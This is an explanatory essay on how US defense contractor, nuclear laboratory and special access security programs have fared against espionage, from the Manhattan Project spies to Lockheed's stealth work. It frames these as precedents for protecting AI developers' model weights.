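# What Defense Contractor and Nuclear Laboratory Security Programs Show About Protecting AI Developers

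## What the programs protect and how their record can be judged

Private companies and contractor-run laboratories design and build most American weapons, so they hold much of what a foreign state might want to steal. Since the Second World War, the federal government has tried to protect it through overlapping programs. Officials classify information, vet the people who handle it, inspect the companies that store it and look for foreign spies. In the last two decades, they have also set cybersecurity rules for contractors' networks. Soviet, Chinese and Russian intelligence services have tried to get past these defenses for eighty years, sometimes with great success. Some writers on AI policy now study the programs as precedents for protecting the companies that build the most capable AI models.

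### Who holds the secrets

Government departments hold some weapons secrets themselves. The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, keeps war plans and the specifications of its weapons. Three laboratories design nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Department of Energy owns these laboratories, but contractors run them and employ their scientists. This arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, in which the Army worked with the University of California. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, has overseen all three laboratories.

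Most other weapons work falls to the defense industrial base (DIB), the companies and organizations that research, design, make and maintain military systems. In *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the number of companies at about 200,000. Roughly three-quarters are small businesses, and many keep sensitive government information on their own computers.

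The government can hardly avoid having sensitive information on private companies' systems. A shop that machines a part needs the drawing of it, and an engineer who designs a radar at a private company creates new secrets on that company's network. Officials therefore have to protect information on systems they neither own nor run, and they do it mainly through contracts. Companies must accept the security rules in these contracts to get defense work, but can otherwise ignore them.

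### Classified, restricted and merely sensitive

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most classified information. It sets three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage. In cases of significant doubt, the official is supposed to choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. Classification normally lasts 10 years, and in most cases no more than 25.

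Nuclear weapons information has a law of its own. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 Congress carried over the Manhattan Project's strict controls and gave the protected information the name Restricted Data, as Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*. Congress thought these weapons so unlike any others that slowing their spread called for extraordinary measures, according to an Energy Department booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), covers all data on three subjects:

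- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition leaves out whatever officials have since declassified or moved to another category.

Under the presidential order, information is unclassified until an official classifies it. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is instead treated as classified from the start, until the Energy Department's director of classification decides otherwise. Restricted Data is also exempt from automatic declassification, according to the department's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010). However, the regulations presume that basic science is unclassified, and the director may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about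 the need to do so.

The two systems also differ in how much private work they cover. The presidential order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit, so a new weapon design by a physicist with no government contract could be Restricted Data, although only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide that it is, and must do so in writing.

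Below all of this is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified and includes many technical drawings. GAO describes CUI as information that the government holds, or that others create or hold for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. In September, the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) reminded agencies that each must run a CUI program and tell its prime contractors which of the information they receive is CUI and how to protect it. DoD contractors that hold CUI must meet 110 security requirements on their own networks. DoD's scheme for checking compliance, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has had a troubled history, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that DoD suspended its implementation in July.

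CUI is important even though no single item is secret. Under the classification order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals something that the items do not reveal separately. A foreign intelligence service can assemble such a collection itself by copying thousands of drawings from dozens of suppliers.

### Clearances and need to know

A person may see classified information only if an agency has judged them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The eligibility judgment is usually called a clearance. It is based on a background investigation and covers information up to a stated classification level. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear work, the best known being the Q clearance.

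Companies also need a facility clearance, which is a government decision that a company may receive classified information up to a stated level. The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the set of rules for granting these clearances and inspecting the companies that hold them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the inspecting and is responsible for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts, according to GAO.

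Need to know is the narrowest of the three conditions. A person meets it only if they require the particular information for an authorized task, so a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read every Top Secret document. How much this protects information depends on who judges the need and how strictly. The Obama administration's rules require agencies to prevent unnecessary access, but also to make classified information as accessible as possible to everyone who qualifies for it. A manager whose project is late has an obvious reason to interpret need to know generously when a cleared engineer is available to help.

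### Insiders, intruders and the people who look for them

Secrets are exposed in two main ways. An insider, meaning someone with authorized access, can steal, leak or mishandle them. In a network intrusion, an outsider breaks into a computer system remotely and copies its data.

A defense against insiders may do little against outside hackers, and vice versa. A background investigation might reveal an employee's debts or foreign loyalties, but it cannot stop a remote hacker. Encryption and firewalls can keep the hacker out but still leave the files open to an employee whose job is to read them. An intruder can also combine the two routes by stealing an employee's password, and then appears on the network as an authorized user.

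Security and counterintelligence are different jobs, even where one office does both. Security means putting barriers around information, such as safes, guards who check badges, access lists, clearances and network controls. These barriers are the same whoever the thief may be. Counterintelligence begins with the adversary. Its staff try to learn which foreign services want a secret, whom they have approached and what they already have, and then to stop or mislead those services. For example, a counterintelligence analyst might investigate why a rival's new warhead resembles an American one.

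An organization can be good at one of these and poor at the other. Strict document control alone will not reveal that a trusted scientist has been meeting a foreign officer for years. A skilled counterintelligence team may identify the scientist but find that nobody recorded which documents he had read.

### Four questions to ask of any measure

"Did it work?" is too coarse a question for a security measure, because a measure can fail in one respect and still be of use in another. Four narrower questions do better:

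- Did it prevent the theft?
- If the theft happened, did the measure delay it?
- Did it detect the theft, and how soon?
- Did it limit what one breach exposed?

Strict secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out of wartime Los Alamos, but that failure does not show how much any one of them was in a position to take.

Each question calls for its own kind of evidence. Prevention is the hardest to show, since it requires knowing that someone tried, or would have tried, and would otherwise have succeeded. Evidence of delay has to come largely from the thief's side, in the form of dates: when the foreign service began looking, when it got the material, when its engineers put it to use. Delay can be valuable even when the theft finally succeeds. If a rival could have developed a component alone in five years, and needed four years to steal it, then most of the secret's value survived. (The figures are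 invented, but the reasoning applies to any secret that loses value with age.)

Detecting a theft can end the loss and lets the owner stop relying on whatever the thief now knows, but it does not bring the secret back. The natural measure of detection is the time between the first theft and its discovery, but investigators can calculate this only for thefts they discovered. The average therefore leaves out the thefts that have gone unnoticed longest, which makes detection look faster than it is. To judge how well a program limited exposure, investigators need to compare what the thief took with what the organization held, which depends on good records of who had access to what.

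### Why the public evidence is lopsided

Failures can become public because prosecutors who charge a spy have to present evidence, and a serious loss tends to bring a congressional or presidential inquiry with a published report. The classification order also bars officials from keeping information secret to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment. This rule does not guarantee candor, but it favors disclosing failures.

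Successes have no comparable way of becoming public. If an agency announced how it had foiled an operation, the adversary would learn which agent or technique to replace. The order also allows officials to classify intelligence sources and methods, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of protection services, so the best evidence on whether a defense works may be secret. Even when suspected nuclear secrets appear in the open literature, the Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming their accuracy.

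Undetected thefts appear in no count, so they make the programs look better than they are, while secret successes make them look worse. Nobody outside the government can say which effect is larger, and probably nobody inside can either. Neither a long list of famous spy cases nor a decade with no known cases therefore shows whether the programs worked overall.

Official statistics are of limited use in judging how well the programs protect secrets. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and documented over 800 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared facilities. These figures measure inspectors' work and contractors' compliance, not how many secrets were lost or kept. A rise in violations next year could mean that contractors had become more careless, inspectors more thorough, or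 companies more willing to report themselves.

Compliance rates have a similar weakness. DoD's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the rules for protecting CUI, but that finding does not show what foreign services took as a result. A company could meet all 110 requirements and still lose its drawings to an employee, while a careless competitor might lose nothing because no one tried to steal from it. Counts of attacks are an even weaker measure. GAO reports that foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year. That is good evidence of a persistent threat, but the total includes only attempts that someone noticed, and a clumsy email counts the same as a ten-year recruitment.

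The more informative evidence tends to come from those doing the spying, through confessions, defectors, intercepted messages and opened archives, which can show what a foreign service wanted and what it received. But much of it emerges decades later, and it is far more extensive for the Soviet Union than for China, so the best-documented thefts are among those least like a modern network intrusion.

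### Model weights and the appeal of these precedents

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Together with the software to run them, they make up a working AI model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it.

Protecting AI developers is now an aim of US policy. The goals of an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 include protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Like a defense contractor, an AI developer is a private company that holds something of strategic value on its own network, and the likely thieves include foreign intelligence services, which are far more patient than ordinary criminals.

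*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, argues for studying such precedents. AI companies already have reasons to guard their intellectual property, and many have the money and skill to do it, but those reasons may be too weak. A company racing its competitors may see security spending as slowing it down, particularly if it believes the others are spending less. It may also spend less than the danger warrants if a breach would hurt the public more than the company. Regulators in other industries have faced the same problem, so the study compares NISP and the DoD contract clause on cybersecurity with the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid and health records.

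Mitch and colleagues draw lessons, good and bad, from these programs but say the programs are not models to copy. They warn that strict rules could slow American developers or shut out smaller ones, and concede that there was too little public data on outcomes to tell which approach protects best.

The definitions above also imply a legal difference. If a company trains a model with its own money for its own customers, the weights fall outside the classification order because the government does not own or control them and did not have them produced. They are not CUI, because that category excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created for one. They are also not Restricted Data unless they contain nuclear weapons information. Defense contractors accepted their security rules as a condition of government business, but an AI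 developer can earn revenue elsewhere. The strictest option in the RAND study, mandatory security standards for developers of high-risk models, would therefore need a new act of Congress.

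## Compartmentation and the spies at wartime Los Alamos

The Army could fence off a Manhattan Project laboratory, read its scientists' mail and send a suspect officer to the Pacific, so the project's security did not depend on contract terms. Even with these powers, at least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union during or just after the war.

The project's commander, General Leslie Groves, called compartmentation "the very heart of security." It means dividing a secret project so that each person sees only part of it. Later secret programs, including today's special access programs, borrowed much from this model.

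### How Groves divided the work

The civilian committees that ran uranium research from 1940 required compartmentation before Groves did, but they applied it mainly to laboratories. The Army extended it to almost everything after taking over in 1942, according to an official history, the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. People had access only to what they needed to know, and supervisors organized employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The Army split up plant blueprints before distributing them, told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several firms so that outsiders could not easily guess the purpose.

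Distance also helped keep the work compartmented. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos, on a remote site in New Mexico, designed the bomb. In June 1943 Groves met Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who directed the reactor research in Chicago, to settle what information the two laboratories could exchange. They agreed to share only what would benefit the work at both places. They excluded details of production reactors, weapons and schedules, and named the people who could take part in the exchange. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive matters.

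Security officers also tried to hide the project's existence. In code, Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and Compton was A. H. Comas. Censors checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and editors agreed not to mention atomic energy. From late 1943, censors also read the mail at Los Alamos. Officials gave workers at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false account of what it made.

Information leaked from the Manhattan Project despite compartmentation. The project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, and investigators found only about a hundred instances of espionage.

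Groves put the schedule ahead of vetting when the two conflicted. Trained scientists were scarce, so he weighed the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute. Oppenheimer is the best-known case. He had given money to Communist-backed causes in the 1930s, and his wife and brother were former Communists. In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves knew the record, judged Oppenheimer loyal and "absolutely essential to the project," and in July ordered his clearance.

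### Open discussion behind the fence

Oppenheimer did not want teams isolated from one another inside Los Alamos, because the parts of the bomb depended on one another too closely. For example, the amount of plutonium the bomb needed depended on how hard the explosives could squeeze it, and both depended on nuclear measurements that other groups were still making. He also had to recruit people who were used to discussing their results with anyone. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left after about a month, complaining that the security policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back."

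By the usual account, Groves reluctantly let the scientific staff talk freely among themselves, including at a regular colloquium, in exchange for their putting up with isolation, a fence and censorship.

This left compartments inside Los Alamos but made them depend more on a person's position than on the subject. Carr (2020), the laboratory's historian, explains in *Oscar Seborer* that technicians and other employees outside the scientific staff received only the information they needed for their tasks. Scientists had broader access and could attend technical meetings across divisions. Two of the four known spies were scientists and two were Army technicians, so comparing them gives some idea of the barrier's effect, although the sample is very small.

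### Klaus Fuchs and the British assurance

Klaus Fuchs had the widest access of the four. He was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited him for the British bomb project. When Fuchs learned what the work was for, he contacted Soviet intelligence through a fellow Communist. He said in his confession that he had complete confidence in Russian policy and believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death. The Soviets also gave him small sums of money, but Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which described the case in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), did not think the money mattered much to him.

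Fuchs reached New York in December 1943 with the British Mission, a group of scientists Britain sent to help the project. He worked there on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that Oak Ridge came to rely on. In August 1944 he moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos and worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a runaway chain reaction. Through his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, he sent the Soviets extensive written data on both the enrichment process and the bomb. He kept passing secrets after returning to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory.

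By 1941, British officials knew of reports from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, that named Fuchs as a Communist. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in 1950 that the Gestapo had accused everybody of being a Communist, and that an inquiry had found no support for the charge. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that the British had no way to check it. On either account, officials treated an unconfirmed accusation much as if they had disproved it. According to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), MI5, the British security service, also had concerns, but Peierls vouched for Fuchs, who got his clearance.

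The Americans then accepted Britain's written assurance that Fuchs was loyal without seeing the evidence. The Army did not ask what the assurance was based on, because the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. The FBI could not provide a separate check. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, testified that the project had not notified him about Fuchs or the British Mission, according to the February 1950 news report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*. Groves had read Oppenheimer's file and overruled the concerns in it, but he had only Britain's assurance about Fuchs.

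Time pressure and the Soviet Union's status as an ally explain part of this. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy added that because the Army was trying to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan, it had to worry about what every employee might let slip, and could not concentrate on screening the few people who would learn the most.

Fuchs's conduct did not give him away either. He was known for obeying security rules scrupulously. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, said that if Fuchs was a spy, he had "played his role absolutely perfectly." In late 1946 Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, told MI5 of concerns about Fuchs. MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947 but discovered nothing, Kassimeris and Price write, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

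### Hall, Greenglass and Seborer

Theodore Hall, the other scientist, was very junior. He graduated from Harvard at 18 and went to Los Alamos the same year. He worked mainly on instruments for the RaLa program, which used a radioactive source to study how implosions behaved. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014), he visited the American Communist Party's office while in New York in October 1944. He eventually met Sergey Kurnakov, a military writer for a Soviet paper, and gave him a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the implosion bomb. Hall said in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons would be dangerous. A Los Alamos National Laboratory history page, written while Hall was alive, describes him as probably a fairly low-level source but notes that little was known about what he gave away.

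David Greenglass was an Army machinist who worked on molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward. Because of compartmentation, he did not know at first that he was helping to build an atomic bomb. Members of a Soviet spy network, who already knew the purpose of the work and wanted to recruit him, told his wife, Ruth, and she told him.

Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him and his wife in November 1944. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Money may have been a distinct factor for him as well, since he accepted $850 for his information. In 1945 he supplied sketches of the bomb and the lens molds, 12 pages of notes, and a list of people at Los Alamos who might be willing to spy. He passed some of this through Rosenberg and some through Gold, who was also Fuchs's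 courier.

Oscar Seborer, the second technician, had studied electrical engineering. The Army moved him from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos in December 1944, and he joined a group working on the circuit that fired all the bomb's detonators at the same instant. He was at the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, in a unit that monitored its seismic effects. His motive seems to have been political, since he came from a strongly Communist family and later settled in Moscow. Klehr and Haynes (2019) made the case public in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, and showed that he reached the Soviets through Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg.

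Nobody has established what Seborer handed over. In 1955 Needleman wrote that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb," then burned the paper. But a 1947 KGB message described Seborer's group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that both accounts could be true because Seborer may have supplied Soviet military intelligence before the KGB took over his group in 1945, though their evidence for this is circumstantial.

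### Venona and the years before discovery

Nobody caught the spies at Los Alamos during the war, although in 1944 the project's security staff thought they were succeeding. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that they wrote in an internal history that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. They did have some successes elsewhere. From early 1943 counterintelligence officers had uncovered sources at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, and by April 1944 the FBI had identified a Soviet agent who was collecting secrets from the Chicago laboratory. The Berkeley sources, however, had worked through local Communist officials and the Soviet consulate, which were obvious places to watch.

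The breakthrough came from Venona, an Army program to decrypt Soviet cables. It began in 1943 because Carter Clarke, the deputy chief of military intelligence, feared that Stalin would negotiate a secret peace with Germany. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers and added random numbers from a one-time pad, a key they were supposed to use only once. Nobody can break the cipher if they follow that rule, but the Soviets had reused some keys. If two messages share a key, a codebreaker can cancel the key by subtracting one message from the other, and work out the two texts by guessing likely words. Meredith Gardner, an Army codebreaker, first broke into the messages in December 1946. The Army eventually read nearly 3,000 of them, some only in part, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

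The cables usually gave cover names, so investigators still had to find the person behind each one. By 1949 they knew that someone in the British Mission, first called REST and later CHARLES, had passed documents in 1944. MI5 suspected both Fuchs and Peierls, but one cable referred to a numbered report by Fuchs, and another mentioned a trip to Chicago that Fuchs had made while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos.

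Prosecutors could not use any of this in court without revealing that the codes had been broken. British investigators found no evidence of spying, and Fuchs's conviction rested solely on his confession, according to Britain's National Archives. After his arrest in February 1950, Fuchs described Gold to the FBI, and Gold's confession led agents to Greenglass. The Soviets generally kept their important sources apart, but they had weakened that separation by using Gold as a courier for both Fuchs and Greenglass.

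Hall had no known link to Gold. A November 1944 cable gave Hall's real name, and the FBI knew of it by 1950. Agents questioned him in 1951 but got no confession. The cables were therefore the only evidence against him, and they stayed secret until 1995. Other suspects escaped prosecution for the same reason, according to Pruitt, a writer for the History Channel. Los Alamos National Laboratory also says that protecting Venona is probably why the FBI never arrested Hall.

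Venona missed Seborer altogether. He left the United States in July 1951, as the FBI was arresting other spies, and defected to the Soviet bloc in 1952. The bureau learned about him only in 1954 and 1955, when Needleman confided in Jack Childs, a Communist who was secretly an FBI informant. Agents limited their inquiries for fear of exposing Childs, and the case stayed hidden in FBI files until Klehr and Haynes pieced it together.

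The table counts from each man's first known theft to the time when investigators identified him. Seborer's dates are the least certain.

| Spy | First known theft | Identified | Gap | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | About 1942 in Britain; 1945 for Los Alamos secrets | 1949 | About 7 years; 4 for Los Alamos | Venona, then his confession |
| Hall | 1944 | 1950 | About 6 years | Venona |
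| Greenglass | 1945 | 1950 | About 5 years | Gold's confession |
| Seborer | By about 1945 | 1955 | About 10 years | FBI informant |

All four spies had left Los Alamos before anyone identified them, so detection came too late to protect the wartime secrets. Detection did end Fuchs's access at Harwell, where he was head of theoretical physics. On August 29, 1949, before he confessed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, Gibson (2025) attributes the test's success to the spies.

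### Whether stricter compartments would have stopped the theft

Stricter compartments would probably not have kept the implosion bomb from the Soviets as long as Fuchs worked on it, because access rules cannot hide a secret from the person producing it. Fuchs was one of the few people who thoroughly understood the physics of implosion, and he wrote many of the laboratory's reports.

Tighter rules could have reduced what else Fuchs learned. Oppenheimer wrote that the British Mission had complete access to all information and reports at Los Alamos, even in areas where it played no direct part. Bethe recalled that Fuchs did not work on the hydrogen bomb but could read any document about it. Hall might have learned less too, although he would still have learned a good deal about implosion from his own experiments.

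Fuchs's months in New York are a better test, because there he worked under Groves's ordinary rules rather than Oppenheimer's. Visitor passes for the British specified whom they could meet, on which dates, and what they could discuss. But Fuchs's task was to calculate how fluctuations in the Oak Ridge plant would affect its output, so he needed to know the number and size of its stages, their temperatures and pressures, and the purity of the product. He also attended a meeting in December 1943 that Groves chaired, which reviewed the plant's pumps, valves and barriers. Karl Cohen, who directed theoretical work on the process at Columbia University, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Fuchs could have reconstructed the whole program from scattered pieces of information.

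Manson Benedict, who had worked for the company that designed the plant, told the committee that the British group's studies were helpful but that none was vital. The project had therefore exposed the design of its main enrichment plant in return for help it could have done without. Officials had applied need to know by asking what information Fuchs needed for his task. They might have kept him away from the plant if they had first asked whether he was needed for the task at all.

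Even that would have left a gap, because Britain did not compartment its own bomb work in the same way, and American rules could do little about what British scientists already knew. Cohen wrote that by the end of 1943 Fuchs undoubtedly had as complete a picture of the Manhattan Project as its most responsible American members. For a couple of years, Moscow's knowledge of the project came chiefly from Britain, according to another account from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

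Compartmentation has a better record with technicians. About 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping and vital information. A Soviet official once asked Greenglass for a mathematical formula for the explosive lenses, which he could not supply. After Gold collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, his Soviet superior told him that Greenglass was not worth visiting again. Greenglass may still have known practical details that Fuchs did not, and his reports let the Soviets check what Fuchs told them.

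Historians have argued about Seborer on the same grounds. In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that he had probably known more than the other three spies. Carr disagrees, arguing that Seborer knew the firing circuit and perhaps something of how technicians assembled the weapon, but nothing about producing uranium or plutonium and little about weapons physics. Carr is persuasive about Seborer's job, but he relies on Seborer's rank, his groups and the access policy to infer what he could have stolen. People did not always follow that policy. Greenglass's testimony suggests that he obtained information well beyond his duties, and the rules let staff leave safes open as long as someone with authorized access was watching.

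Compartments also do not fully explain why the technicians gave away so little. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that the average employee lacked the education to understand and convey the main secrets. Even a machinist who had read every report at Los Alamos would have struggled to explain implosion to a Soviet physicist. Compartments probably limited the damage, but the surviving evidence does not let us separate their effect from that of the technicians' limited education.

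### The price in speed

Groves denied any trade-off between secrecy and speed. He argued that compartments improved efficiency because they made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) reports that he also saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. The scientists' complaints may therefore have seemed less important to him than they did in the laboratories.

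Many of those complaints came from people who accepted the need for secrecy. In December 1942 Compton suggested freeing more senior people from the restrictions. Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. The physicist James Franck conceded in 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

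Leo Szilard, a physicist and one of compartmentation's harshest critics, told Congress that the project could have recognized 18 months earlier that it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, but that the people who held the relevant facts were in different compartments. If he was right, compartmentation delayed the United States by about as long as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's lowest estimate of the time the spies saved the Soviet Union. Both figures are informed guesses at best, and Szilard was not a neutral witness.

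Groves's efficiency argument fits the factories much better than the laboratories. An operator at Oak Ridge could run a machine correctly while believing a false account of what it made, but a physicist who saw only half of a problem could easily miss that a colleague in another city had already solved the other half.

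## Special access programs

The closest modern counterpart to a Manhattan Project compartment is the special access program (SAP), a classified program with tighter access lists and security rules than its classification level alone would require. The best-known SAPs produced stealth aircraft. Much of the open evidence on how well the extra rules work comes from these stealth programs, because some are now public and two of their engineers went to prison.

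### How DoD sets one up

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows a SAP if a law requires one, or if the threat to certain information is so exceptional that the ordinary rules for its classification level would not protect it. DoD groups similar secrets under broad headings called umbrellas, which divide into compartments and sub-compartments. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), a newly identified secret goes through these steps:

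1. A military service or senior DoD office asks DoD's central SAP office to open a project, which receives a number and a temporary place in the system.
2. Within 45 days, the sponsor submits a plan. It describes the secret in plain language, explains why ordinary controls are insufficient, and sets conditions for ending the program.
3. A working group of SAP officials from across DoD considers whether the secret fits into an existing SAP. If it does, the central office's director can put it there.
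4. If the secret is new and novel, the deputy secretary of defense must approve the SAP that will protect it.
5. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project goes to termination unless it has a waiver.

Before creating a new umbrella, DoD must also notify the congressional defense committees in writing and wait 30 days. A committee of senior officials then reviews every SAP annually to decide whether it still needs the protection. In principle, these deadlines make temporary secrecy less likely to become permanent through neglect.

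The sponsor's plan must also propose whether DoD will acknowledge that the program exists. Programs fall into three categories, depending on that choice and on whether reports to Congress are waived.

| Category | What DoD admits publicly | Who in Congress normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That the program exists, but not its details | Members of the defense committees, and of the intelligence committees for intelligence programs |
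| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The same members |
| Waived | Nothing | Only the chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager of each committee |

The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section requires the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees by March 1 each year. The report gives the total budget request for these programs and, for each program, a short description, its milestones and its past costs. The secretary can waive the standard reports for an unacknowledged program if reporting would harm national security.

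Even for non-waived SAPs, few people in Congress can study the details. Each party on a committee may have one professional staff member with access to all the non-waived SAPs that the committee oversees, and members' personal staff get no access. Contractors may not give SAP material to Congress without the central office's approval.

### Getting on the access list

Someone who already has access to a special access program (SAP) must nominate each new candidate. An approving official then checks whether the candidate has the right clearance, meets the program's personnel security requirements, needs to know the information, and will contribute to the work or its oversight. In checking the last point, the official comes close to asking whether the program needs the candidate's help at all. Asking that question might have kept the design of the Oak Ridge plant from Klaus Fuchs.

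Candidates also sign a nondisclosure agreement for the program and become subject to random polygraph tests on counterintelligence questions. DoD records everyone's access in a single database, so investigators of a leak should at least know whom to question. People may handle SAP material only in facilities DoD has accredited for it and process it only on computer systems DoD has authorized for it. DoD securely destroys the computer equipment when it goes out of service.

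Some rules make SAPs less compartmentalized. A person with access to one level of a SAP normally gets access to everything beneath it. For programs that DoD wants to share widely across the armed forces, approving officials also consider whether a candidate could help related programs collaborate, but they may not consider this for more restricted programs. DoD has in effect adopted Oppenheimer's view of secrecy for the widely shared programs and Groves's for the restricted ones.

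### Have Blue and the F-117

Stealth aircraft reflect so little radar energy that air defenses detect them late or not at all. Some of the underlying theory was never secret. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published work in Moscow in 1962 on how edges scatter radio waves, and Lockheed engineers later used it to predict how much radar energy an aircraft would reflect. The United States had to protect the application of the theory, namely the aircraft's shape, coatings and test results.

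Lockheed first flew Have Blue, a small stealth test aircraft, in Nevada on December 1, 1977. The F-117, the combat aircraft developed from it, first flew in June 1981 and was ready for combat in October 1983. DoD did not admit that the F-117 existed until it released one blurry photograph on November 10, 1988, more than seven years after the aircraft's first flight and almost 11 years after Have Blue's.

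The government disclosed the secret in stages. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States had learned to build aircraft that radar could not easily detect. Soviet intelligence therefore knew there was something to look for before the F-117 had flown. DoD continued to hide the aircraft's existence, appearance and base from the public, most of Congress and most of the Air Force. Pilots trained at night from a remote Nevada airfield, where an older type of jet provided a cover story. After an F-117 crashed in California in July 1986, the Air Force closed off the site and refused to identify the aircraft.

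By then, many people suspected that a stealth fighter existed, but they did not know what it looked like. A toy company sold a model of a supposed "F-19" with smooth curves, while the real aircraft was made of flat panels. The aircraft's shape therefore seems to have stayed secret longer than its existence. This evidence covers only what the public knew, and Soviet intelligence may have known more.

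Secrecy also made the aircraft harder to use. DoD disclosed it partly so that pilots could fly in daylight and train with other units. Two pilots had died in night crashes in 1986 and 1987.

### Missing documents at Lockheed and Northrop

In 1986, Lockheed employees told a House subcommittee that they were worried about document security at the company's plant in Burbank, California. GAO's *Information Security* (1986) describes what auditors found in one large special access program there. GAO agreed not to name the program as a condition of access, but Lockheed was then building the F-117, which was still secret, in Burbank.

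Lockheed's own inventory found 1,460 discrepancies among about 40,000 Secret and Top Secret items. Employees had signed forms certifying that they witnessed the destruction of documents that still existed. When employees transferred or retired, the company did not reassign responsibility for the documents charged to them.

Lockheed handled its ordinary classified work much better than the SAP, though the document control systems had basically the same design. The Defense Investigative Service, a predecessor of DCSA, inspected the ordinary work twice a year but not the SAP. DoD's security representative at the plant was supposed to oversee the SAP's documents, but had too much other work and little experience in the field. GAO tested the ordinary system only lightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that regular outside inspection improved document control.

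GAO's *Information Security* (1987), a November follow-up, reports that a fuller inventory found 4,343 discrepancies. Lockheed considered all but 586 resolved. The DoD representative counted 2,192 as unresolved, mainly because he did not accept the company's explanation that employees had accidentally destroyed 1,461 documents without recording it.

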